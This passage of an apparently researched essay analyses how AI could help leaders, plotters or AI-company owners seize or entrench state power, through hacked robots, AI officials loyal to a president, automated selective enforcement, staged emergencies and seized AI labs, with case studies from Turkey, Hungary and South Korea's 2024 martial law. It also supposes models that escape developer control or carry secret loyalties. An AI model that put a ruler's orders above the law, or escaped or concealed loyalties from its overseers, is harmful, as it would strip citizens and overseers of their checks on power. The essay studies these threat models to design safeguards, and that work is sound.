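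A British case suggests that disrupting a government is far from taking power. In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an attack and took a range of services offline as a precaution. Payments continued, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding. The online platform for Universal Credit, a major benefit, came back after six days, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. The department had trouble working for most of a week, but there was no doubt about who governed the country. Nobody is known to have wanted to replace the government, so the case can't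 show what the same attack would do during a succession dispute or under a leader looking for a pretext for emergency rule.

Defenders can use the new tools too. When AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. But ministries have to make the fixes, and many run old software that is hard to patch. The NCSC says the AI-assisted attacks reported since September 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, after which even a plotter with no special access could use them against any weaknesses not yet fixed.

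The argument about coalition size is probably strongest for weak states. A third commenter expected the first targets to be countries that are poorly administered, depend heavily on a few digital systems, and have little civilian control over the army. In such a country, a few officers may already be enough for a coup, and a night of confusion caused by a cyberattack could help them succeed.

### Turning an army's machines

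Plotters would also need fewer officers if they could capture robot soldiers by hacking them, a route that Davidson and colleagues describe. The forum post says Mythos makes this route feel more like a near-term threat than a speculative forecast.

Weapons are vulnerable to hacking. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that military testers had found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people gained full control of a system within a day. They did this without AI, so a lack of hacking skill doesn't seem to be what has stopped people from seizing power by hacking weapons.

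States have been better protected by the limits of their own weapons, which can't yet occupy a building or do the rest of a soldier's work, and Mythos doesn't change this. How soon this route to power opens depends on when armies deploy machines that can do these jobs. By then, both attackers and defenders will have much better AI than Mythos or Astra.

An army could fit its robots with a manual switch so that nearby soldiers could stop any robot that was following false orders. A remote hacker could not reach the switch, but disloyal soldiers near the robots could use it to stop those still obeying the government.

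## Elected leaders who remove the limits on their power

An elected president already directs the police, appoints senior officials and proposes laws. He can become very hard to remove by using these powers against the people whose job is to restrain him, with no need for hackers, robots or a plot among officers. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) finds that each step of this process, called executive aggrandizement, either goes to some sort of vote or is legally decreed by an elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it.

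### Referees, opponents and rules

Daniel Ziblatt, who wrote *How Democracies Die* with Steven Levitsky, compared the process to a football match in an interview with Wisconsin Public Radio. He said leaders such as Hugo Chávez first tried to capture the referees, meaning courts, prosecutors and investigators. According to Shortform's summary of the book, the leader then uses these institutions against politicians, business leaders and journalists who oppose him, and finally changes the rules of political competition. The order makes sense because a leader who attacks his opponents while the courts are still independent may lose in court.

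Turkey followed this order only loosely. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. In 2004, years before the main changes to the courts, it revised the penal code to let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. A 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. It also let the legislature, instead of the courts, decide which parties could field candidates. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister control over disciplining judges, and more than 3,000 of them lost their posts within six months. Bermeo proposes no fixed order, and leaders may start with whichever institution is weakest.

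Some of the pressure on journalists in Turkey came through private employers. Media companies often belonged to groups that depended on government contracts, and employing a journalist who criticized the government could put those contracts at risk. More than 80 journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone.

Haggard and Kaufman (2021) compare sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and emphasize polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and small steps that divide and disorient the opposition. Small steps work well against opponents who need to coordinate. If a president closes parliament, everyone knows to protest that day, but if he changes how a council appoints judges, some of his opponents will think the change too minor to risk anything for, and those who would protest can't count on the others to join them.

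### How often self-coups succeed

Bermeo found that outright self-coups by elected leaders had become rare. She lists five in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, but only one democracy, Niger, had one between 2000 and 2013. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade.

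These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bermeo's figures end in 2013 and cover only leaders who suspended the constitution outright. Chin and Wright also count other illegal attempts to keep power, such as Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 self-coups by national leaders in general between 1950 and 2022, and reports that existing datasets differ significantly in which events they count as self-coups.

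More than 80% of the self-coups in Chin and Wright's data succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%. The gap between self-coups and other coups may be a little wider than the difference between these rates, because the Cline Center's list includes some self-coups.

The main reason for the gap is probably that inaction favours whoever is already in office. If officers and officials do nothing, a coup against a president fails but a president's self-coup succeeds, because soldiers and civil servants already take his orders. To stop a self-coup, his opponents have to coordinate a refusal to obey him, often within hours.

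A leader in office also has more to lose, so he may wait for better odds. Suppose a president would lose four times as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding. By the same rule as for the indifferent commander, he then waits until his chance is

4 / (1 + 4) = 80%.

The ratio of four is invented, but leaders do have a lot to lose from a failed self-coup. Chin and Wright found only one who stayed in office for more than a year afterward. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office has less to lose and might attempt a self-coup with a lower chance of success.

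The statistics also miss the leaders who were most successful at working through the law. Chin and Wright exclude Evo Morales because the courts gave him permission in 2017 to run for another term as president of Bolivia. A leader who has already captured the courts may never need a self-coup, so a low count of self-coups doesn't show that a country's checks on its leader still work.

When self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party leaders defect. According to GIGA, a German research institute, scholars agree that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. South Korea's president imposed martial law in December 2024 without first securing the support of his party's leaders, and had to lift it within hours.

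### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues describe an executive coup that runs from AI-assisted election landslides to the end of the legislature. They don't explain how the head of state gets past the courts, although his selective prosecution of opponents works only if judges convict. The other steps depend on labour that a leader now has to get from people, and some are more plausible than others.

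The most direct change would be to replace officials with AI. According to *How Democracies Die*, leaders usually take control of neutral institutions by quietly firing civil servants and other non-partisan officials and appointing loyalists. But loyal people with the right skills are scarce, and some of them refuse orders on principle. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about AI in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Suppose a commission has 200 clerks who check the signatures on candidates' nomination papers. To keep an opponent off the ballot, a president needs some of them to reject valid signatures and the others to keep quiet. If AI systems that put his orders first do the checking, he no longer needs the clerks' cooperation. The candidate can still appeal to a court, so the president has good reason to take control of the courts first.

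AI could also help governments enforce laws that they have too few staff to enforce fully. Under Rafael Correa, Ecuador made journalists and media outlets legally liable for information that the authorities did not consider true, verified, timely and put in context. Most newspapers probably break such a rule every day. Officials can't read everything, so they have to choose whom to investigate. A language model could check every article, and the government could then prosecute only its critics.

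This is selective enforcement, which is difficult to fight in court because each case may be sound. The editor did break the rule. He objects that others broke it too and were not charged, but he can prove this only with records that the government holds.

AI would also reduce the work of drafting laws and suing opponents. Erdoğan's party needed lawyers and officials to write 500 laws, and its opponents needed time to read them. AI makes both tasks faster, so a government might gain little against a well-organized parliamentary opposition. It would gain more against a small newspaper that it sued forty times. AI could help the editors write their defence, but they would still have to appear in court, and they might close the paper before winning.

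The evidence that AI messaging wins elections is weaker. Viktor Orbán, who had governed Hungary for 16 years, used AI-made propaganda in the 2026 campaign and lost by a wide margin. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a brief by D-Hub, concludes that the propaganda failed to persuade voters and that his opponent, Péter Magyar, turned it into material for his own campaign. D-Hub campaigns against authoritarian leaders, so it has an incentive to reach this conclusion. The economy was also stagnating, and even good propaganda might not have overcome that. The executive-coup scenario assumes much more capable AI, but it also requires voters to keep believing a government whose record they can see for themselves.

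### From identifying critics to silencing them

To silence a critic, a government has to identify him, find a legal or personal weakness, put pressure on him and neutralize him, which can mean that he goes to prison, leaves the country, loses his job or just stops speaking. To find a weakness, tax officials can look for unpaid taxes, and intelligence agencies can look for blackmail material. AI is most useful in the first two stages, because they consist largely of reading and comparing records. The last two usually require someone with legal authority, such as a prosecutor or a border official.

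Once a state has identified a protester, it may need little else to punish them. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of facial recognition cameras that the city had presented as a way to catch criminals. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for demonstrating without notifying the authorities. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, and warned that such use of facial recognition could deter others from protesting. OVD-Info, a Russian rights group, has since recorded cases in which police used the cameras to stop activists before they reached a protest.

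The United States used AI to look for critics among foreign students. In March 2025, State Department officials told Axios that they were using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The government said it was protecting the country from supporters of terrorism and that nobody had a right to a visa. The students were vulnerable because officials could withdraw their immigration status without a criminal trial.

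It is unclear how much the AI contributed. At a trial that July, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts borrowed from other units had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website run by pro-Israel activists. The analysts wrote reports on a few hundred people at most. The evidence that the policy as a whole silenced people is stronger. Foreign academics testified that they had stopped speaking publicly or attending protests, and in September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated their freedom of speech.

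Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt argue in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States took an authoritarian turn in 2025, and that it moved faster and further than Venezuela, Turkey or Hungary did in the first year under Chávez, Erdoğan or Orbán. They add that the outcome is far from settled. The visa case gives some support to both judgements, since the government punished people for their opinions and a court then ruled against it.

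### What cheaper investigations buy

Suppose a government has $20 million a year to investigate its critics. If each investigation takes a human investigator a few weeks and costs $2,000, the budget pays for 10,000 investigations. If AI reduces the cost to $20, the same budget pays for a million.

Say one investigation in 20 finds an offence a prosecutor could use, the courts can hear 2,000 extra cases a year, and one investigation in 1,000 becomes public.

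| | At $2,000 each | At $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Usable offences found | 500 | 50,000 |
| Trials the courts can hold | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Trials held | 500 | 2,000 |
| Investigations that become public | 10 | 1,000 |

Investigations become a hundred times cheaper, but the government gets only four times as many trials, 2,000 a year instead of 500. At that rate, the courts would need 25 years to hear all 50,000 cases. Reporters have a thousand cases to write about instead of ten, and voters are more likely to know one of the people involved. Prosecutors also have to agree to bring the charges. If one in a hundred refuses and publicly explains why, the number of such refusals rises from five to twenty a year.

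The government also gains in ways that the number of trials doesn't measure. With 50,000 offences to choose from, it can prosecute the 2,000 people it most wants to stop, or those whose offences are least sympathetic. It could instead keep to 10,000 investigations and spend only $200,000. A legislature that examined the budget would probably notice $20 million, but $200,000 could easily go unnoticed among a ministry's computing costs.

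The government could bypass the courts with threats, privately telling all 50,000 people what it has found and what will happen if they keep criticizing it. Many would give in. But they would all know about the scheme, and if they found one another, they would learn how many critics the government has. Threats to a few hundred judges, editors and party donors would be less likely to leak and might achieve more.

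Leaders can also use administrative penalties to get around limits on their power, and automation can multiply these penalties quickly. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated system, which critics named Robodebt, to compare welfare payments with tax records and demand money back. The system raised about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as officials had raised by hand in a year. Its stated aim was to recover overpayments, and most of the welfare recipients affected were not critics of the government. But when some of them complained in the press, a minister's office gave journalists personal information about them. A royal commission later called this use of recipients' information an abuse of power.

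Australia's checks worked, but slowly. The government gave up the central method in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later promised to repay about 470,000 debts. Until then, the demands took effect without a judge's approval, and it was up to each recipient to object. A government that wanted to harass its opponents could do a lot of damage in three years, especially if an election fell during that time.

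When courts and the press do not restrain a state, the number of people it punishes can rise almost as fast as the number it identifies. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal Chinese documents about a police data system in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim minority. In one week of June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the documents called education and training and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Together, these groups made up two-thirds of the people flagged. China says it was preventing terrorism through vocational training and has dismissed the documents as fabricated. Few of these people were political critics, but a state can use the same methods against its political opposition.

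### What opponents and auditors can do

Journalists, opposition parties and auditors can use the same tools if they have access. A newspaper could use a good model to read every new law on the day it appears and explain what it does. This would make small steps less disorienting, although the newspaper would still have to persuade people that a particular step was worth resisting.

Auditors could also expose selective enforcement by comparing many cases. Suppose opposition donors own 10% of a country's businesses and the tax office prosecutes 1,000 business owners. If politics played no part and donors broke the rules as often as everyone else, about 100 of those prosecuted would be donors. If 400 are, chance can't explain the difference. The government could reply that opposition donors cheat more often. To test that, an auditor needs to see the violations that the tax office found but didn't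 prosecute.

The balance of power depends more on who can see the government's records than on who has the better AI. The state can combine tax, travel and police data that a newspaper has no legal way to obtain. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should serve only legitimate state functions and that several parties should oversee it. To enforce this, the overseers would need to see what officials asked the systems to do. Someone must also be able to act on what they find, whether an independent court, a legislature willing to vote against the leader, or voters in an election he can lose.

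Hungary still had such an election after 16 years of Orbán's government. Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority in April 2026 although the electoral system favoured the governing party, according to Malay Mail's *Hungary’s Orban concedes defeat after 16 years as opposition’s Magyar wins landslide* (2026). Turnout was a record 79.5%, and Orbán conceded the same day. *Breaking the Spell* attributes much of the win to ordinary organizing. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, his party had over 2,500 local groups, and his campaign used little AI content.

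The electoral rules ended up helping Tisza, which won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, or 71%. Rules that reward the largest party help whoever leads it, so a leader who writes them has to stay popular or change them before his party loses its lead. A leader with good AI forecasts might foresee that loss earlier than Orbán did. He could then rewrite the rules again, or keep the strongest challenger off the ballot while he still had officials who would do it.

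In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Kim Lane Scheppele (2026) considers undoing Orbán's changes harder than defeating him. Magyar's government has begun to reshape the courts and the media, using a majority large enough to change the constitution. *Breaking the Spell* asks how much latitude the government's supporters should allow it. An AI system built to find offences among a government's critics would also pass to the next government. A leader who has such a system has more to fear from losing an election, because his successor could use it against him.

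## Crises and emergency powers

An elected leader who weakens the courts and the press step by step may need years, and he can lose an election before he finishes. Most constitutions allow a state of emergency, which can suspend many of the limits on his power overnight.

### How emergency powers work

About 90% of constitutions have emergency provisions. These specify who may declare an emergency and on what grounds, who has to approve it, what the government may then do, and how the emergency ends. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024) traces how these rules have changed.

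| Share of constitutions in which | Earlier | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state can declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Someone else has to approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| The government can suspend rights | 70% (1950) | 69% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |
| The emergency has a time limit, and the legislature must approve any extension | 19% (1979) | 36% |

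During an emergency, the government can often censor the press, ban meetings and strikes, search homes without a warrant, and deploy soldiers inside the country. In many countries, the head of state can also rule by decree.

The safest rules let someone other than the person using emergency powers end the emergency. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each extension should need a larger majority in parliament than the last. If the requirement rose to 80% in a parliament of 200, any 41 members could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

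Written rules restrain leaders less than one might hope. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that democracies and autocracies both average 0.31 on an index of emergency powers that runs from 0 to 1. They also find that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when declaring one is easy, but no more over political turmoil. A president in a political fight may therefore declare an emergency whether or not the constitution makes it easy.

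The evidence that emergency powers save lives is poor, although governments justify them on that ground. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of the same severity. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

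Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) combined records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 with experts' ratings of how democratic each country was. After controlling for factors such as economic development and inequality, it found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) put the figure at 75%.

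That is a relative increase. If a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. But Lührmann and Rooney report in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that 86% of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency later collapsed.

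The harder problem is showing that emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already means to stay in power has more reason to declare an emergency, and a war or a wave of terrorism can both prompt an emergency and damage democracy directly. Controls for wealth and inequality don't capture a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this when they compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

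Erdoğan had weakened Turkey's courts well before the 2016 coup attempt. Under the emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. He might have done all this without the emergency, but probably not in two years.

Emergency powers may also matter less than other effects of a crisis. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy mostly by leading states to expand their security apparatus and by making politics more hostile to opposition. If so, much of the damage would remain even if the emergency ended on schedule.

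### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials and was cutting his budget. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on live television. The constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, which did not exist, and requires the cabinet to deliberate. Yoon called 11 ministers to his office, told them what he was going to do and left to make his speech once he had a quorum. The Supreme Court later found that the meeting could not have constrained him, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*.

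AI officials could not have stopped the speech, but they might have noticed that the paperwork was defective. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), ministers had not countersigned the proclamation and Yoon had not announced who the martial law commander was. An AI that checked such requirements could have refused to circulate the order, but one that put the president first would have prepared better papers. His opponents could then have argued only that there was no real crisis, which is harder for an AI to judge.

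The decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and police closed off the Assembly. Some legislators climbed over the walls and others never got in. Lifting martial law required a majority of all 300 members, or 151, and 190 voted. Police could have stopped the motion from passing by keeping out 40 more.

An automated cordon could well have watched the wall and reported anyone climbing it. That takes far less skill than most of a soldier's work, and cameras and drones can already do part of it. A person or machine would still have had to stop the climbers.

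Special forces flew to the National Assembly by helicopter and broke windows to get in. They were late because an officer responsible for Seoul's airspace withheld clearance when nobody would explain the flight. The Asia News Network commentary *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that if they had arrived 40 minutes earlier and carried out their orders quickly, the Assembly could not have voted. An AI system in the officer's position might also have refused an unexplained flight if it followed the ordinary rules, but it would have cleared the flight at once if it gave priority to the president's orders.

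Yoon then called Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, told him that the Assembly still lacked a quorum, and ordered him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. According to Kwak's testimony in Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, he asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting the electricity, and they said no. Kwak halted the troops. He also missed Yoon's next call, The Korea Times (2024) reports.

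If the president had used robots loyal to him, there would have been no field commanders to object. Robots designed to obey the law might have refused the president's orders even if they couldn't tell whether the declaration of martial law was valid, because the South Korean constitution preserves the National Assembly's right to end martial law.

The soldiers' reasons for holding back are less clear. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwak said he judged the order clearly illegal. But he had already sent the troops there, and one of his officers had warned only that pushing further would be dangerous. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) credits the trials that followed the army's 1980 massacre of civilians in Gwangju, which taught officers that courts might punish them for unlawful orders. The threat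 of prison would not deter a robot, and the danger to the crowd might not either, unless its designers had made it take that danger into account.

Some stories of refusal may also be too flattering. South Koreans praised Colonel Cho Seong-hyun for stopping reinforcements at a bridge on the way to the Assembly, but prosecutors have since indicted him for his part in the insurrection. They have evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*. The Constitutional Court found, more cautiously, that the vote succeeded because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Passive obedience was enough, much as it was for Colonel Balbas in Manila. Soldiers who obey this way are also the ones a ruler would lose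 least by replacing with machines.

The Assembly voted unanimously at about 1 a.m. to lift martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party in favour. The constitution required him to comply, but he did not lift it until about 4:30. Human soldiers began to leave the Assembly soon after the vote. Robots that took orders only from Yoon could have stayed for those three and a half hours and arrested the legislators.

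The Assembly impeached Yoon at the second attempt, on 14 December, suspending his powers. In early January 2025 his guards stopped investigators from arresting him, but most of them stood aside when the police returned twelve days later in much greater numbers. An automated guard might have kept resisting on behalf of the suspended president, unless its designers had given someone else the authority to call it off. The Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none on 4 April.

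In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He maintains that martial law was a lawful use of his powers, and an appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. A separate seven-year sentence, partly for obstructing his arrest, became final in July 2026. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that South Korea's defence ministry is considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them. If the ministry ever replaces those soldiers with machines, it will have to decide whether the same rules apply to the machines.

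### When AI causes the crisis

An AI-assisted attack, an accident with an AI system or mass unemployment could give a leader a real emergency to exploit. The harm has to exceed, or seem to exceed, what ordinary government can handle. The November 2026 attack on Britain's pensions ministry fell far short of this.

The leader also needs legal grounds. By 2017, 39% of constitutions with emergency provisions listed internal security as a ground and 26% listed general danger, but only 8% listed an economic emergency. A president facing mass unemployment would therefore often have to wait for riots or stretch another ground to cover it. Unemployment also builds up over months, which gives a legislature time to respond with ordinary laws, so a sudden attack on the power grid would be easier to use as a reason for emergency powers.

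Even then, the emergency only gives him authority on paper. He still needs people or machines to enforce his orders, as Yoon found.

### When a crisis brings AI in

Any crisis can lead a government to adopt AI systems before it has settled whose orders they obey. Davidson and colleagues imagine a hurried purchase of robot soldiers, for example. This matters only if suitable systems are nearly ready, officials can skip the usual checks, and the crisis lasts long enough to install the systems. Yoon's six hours of martial law were far too short. Hungary, by contrast, spent years under successive emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries.

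AI may make civil servants as easy to replace in a crisis as soldiers. If it could do their jobs, a purge like Turkey's would disrupt the government much less. The purge would also be harder to reverse, because the posts would no longer exist by the time a court ordered the officials reinstated.

In a real war, deploying military AI quickly can be justified, because an army that waits for perfect rules could lose soldiers or territory. But a legislature can decide in peacetime whose orders the AI must refuse, so that this is already settled when a crisis requires speed.

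### When the crisis is false

Yoon had no convincing crisis to point to. He cited election fraud and obstruction by the opposition, and later told the Constitutional Court that martial law had been only a warning. The court replied that martial law requires an actual crisis that the police can't manage, as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In a separate case, a court sentenced him to 30 years over October 2024 drone flights towards Pyongyang, which prosecutors say were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. He is also appealing that sentence.

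AI could make a false emergency cheaper and less risky to stage. A leader could fabricate intercepted messages, or have hackers damage a bank and leave traces that pointed to a foreign state. South Korean prosecutors allege that President Yoon Suk Yeol sent drones over Pyongyang in 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. North Korea might have fired back, a risk that fabricated messages don't carry.

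A leader who uses false evidence of an attack to justify emergency powers has to convince the people who can check it, such as intelligence analysts, foreign governments and security companies, at least until he has arrested his main opponents. This is much easier if his own agencies have the only AI good enough to trace an attack. Forged evidence would be less useful if analysts outside his control could examine the original data, or if officials refused to act on a single agency's attribution.

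Soldiers also have to see how the supposed threat justifies their orders. Evidence of a foreign cyberattack might persuade an officer to guard a power station, but it would give him no reason to drag legislators out of their chamber. A plotter would have to invent a threat that involved the legislators, for example by accusing them of working for the enemy, and their colleagues and families would immediately dispute it.

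### An emergency over AI itself

The most awkward case is an emergency in which the danger comes from AI and the government responds by taking over the companies that build it. For example, a model might escape its developer's control, or spies might be about to steal a model that could disable an army's defences.

The safety argument for a government takeover of AI companies is strong. A company that pauses development alone may only let its competitors get ahead, but a government in charge of all of them could make them pause together. It could also protect the models against foreign spies better than most companies can, and it would take the strongest systems away from chief executives who might use them to seize power.

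The head of state already commands the army and the police. A government takeover of the AI companies would also give him exclusive access to the strongest AI, and the companies could no longer refuse his requests or check one another's models for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build safeguards against coups into any centralized project they do create.

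A president who wanted to seize an AI company would need legal authority, or courts too slow to stop him. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so, and he gave the mills back. A president who held an AI company for 55 days could copy its models before returning it. If automated research were running ten times as fast as research does today, he would also have gained the equivalent of 18 months of progress, which no court could undo.

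A president who seized an AI company would also need its staff, as long as people still did the research. When Truman seized the steel mills, he left the companies' managers in place to run them. AI engineers who distrusted the president could resign, which might stop the project. Once AI did their work, he could take over the company without their cooperation.

Much of the safety argument supports a power to stop dangerous work, which a legislature could grant without letting the president use the models. Inspectors could halt training and seal the systems while legislators decided what to do next. This would be enough after an accident, but it would not satisfy a government that expected a rival state to continue and wanted the models for defence. In that case the legislature could still require its approval of the emergency authority within days, keep technical staff inside the project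 and demand a larger majority for each extension, as Ackerman proposes. The president would have the models in the meantime, so these checks would work only if the systems had been set up to reject the president's commands once the authority expired.

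## From AI wealth to control of the state

Unlike a president who takes over an AI company, the company's owner doesn't command the police or the army, but he may have a great deal of money. Besides bribing individual gatekeepers, he could pay for campaigns and lobbyists, buy media, make the state depend on his products, or build his own armed force.

### How rich the company would have to be

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The US government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, a hundred times as much. A company that doubled its revenue every year would take almost seven years to grow a hundredfold, and one that tripled it would take a little over four. But $7 trillion is nearly a quarter of what the US economy produces in a year. To earn that much, the company would have to use its AI to do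 a large share of the country's work, or sell to much of the world. Revenue also overstates what an owner can spend on politics, because the company first has to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

Election campaigns cost far less than running a government. Candidates and outside groups spent roughly $15 billion on all the federal elections of 2024, so $70 billion would have paid for those campaigns more than four times over. An AI company's owner is therefore more likely to be limited by what money can achieve in politics than by how much he has.

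### AI money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation of AI, started in August 2025. It works through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Amodei, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

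Public First spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Some donors gave much more in total. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Musk, who has many business interests besides AI, gave Republican causes at least $445 million.

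Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Musk put more than $200 million into the Senate race in Texas and his candidate lost. His own super PAC spent money on 44 federal races. By the next morning its candidates had lost 29 and won three, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). Leading the Future did much better, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected. It is hard to judge the effect of the money from either record, because Musk chose close races in a bad year for his party, and many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway.

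The AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost despite his side's larger budget. OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million.

Spending on lobbying is much smaller but growing. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a total of $5.79 million from the companies' own filings. The totals differ because the companies use different accounting methods.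 OpenAI's share was $1.53 million, less than 0.01% of a quarter's revenue at the reported rate. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

### What the money changes

Researchers have mostly found that campaign money changes votes less than donors hope. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, to control for differences in their appeal. An extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party, so primaries may be a better investment for a company.

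The effect on laws is harder to measure, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations had no significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. But donations do buy access. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials attended three to four times as often if the group said the visitors were donors.

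Lobbying seems to work best on narrow provisions that few voters notice. One study of a 2004 tax break for multinational companies estimated that companies lobbying for it gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. On larger questions, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the richer side had little advantage and that defenders of existing policy usually won.

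A company that only wants to stay unregulated has an easier task than one that wants new powers. NDTV Profit points out that a federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can often block or weaken it. Someone who wanted to take control of the courts or the police would face the same obstacles, along with opposing donors and voters who, in 2026, distrusted the industry. Two-thirds said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But donors can still benefit when their candidates lose, because money also decides which issues politicians discuss, a political spending expert argues in *He basically gets to steer a political party* (Rogelberg, 2026).

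### Owning what people read

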